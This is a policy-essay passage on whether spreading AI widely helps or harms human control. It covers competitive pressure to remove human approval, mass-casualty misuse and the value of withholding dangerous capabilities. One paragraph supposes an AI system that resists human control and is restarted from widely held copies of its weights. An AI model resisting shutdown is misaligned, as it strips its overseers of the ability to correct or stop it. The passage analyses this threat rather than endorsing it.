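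The spread of AI would not by itself prevent an organisation from controlling its own systems. A hospital can overrule its diagnostic model however many other people have copies. Competition is a greater threat to this kind of control. If companies that let AI make decisions without human approval are faster and cheaper, their rivals may have to do the same or go out of business. A law that requires human approval can protect careful companies from that pressure, but only when it comes from competitors who have to obey the law.

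Controlling what everyone else does with AI is much harder. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, even if they were certain to be punished. If ten million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them this way, we would expect ten attackers, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. A government could carefully control its own AI and still fail to protect people from such attackers.

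Society can recover from a single misuse of many capabilities. Banks lose money to fraud every day and survive because they can block accounts, refund customers and improve their checks. A society can live with widely available AI that helps fraudsters if it can keep repairing the damage, but it cannot rely on repair if a single attack could kill most people or permanently remove their ability to respond. Withholding a capability that dangerous is most valuable before its first release and nearly useless after enough people have copies.

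The same is true of an AI system that resists human control. Its developer may be able to switch it off everywhere if the developer holds every copy of the weights, but if thousands of people have copies, someone could restart it after everyone else had shut it down.

In other cases, spreading AI widely can help people keep control, because they don't have to depend on a single company. When several groups have comparable systems, they can check one another's claims and build their own defences. This helps most when defence is at least as easy as attack. If attack is much easier, each additional group adds more danger than protection.
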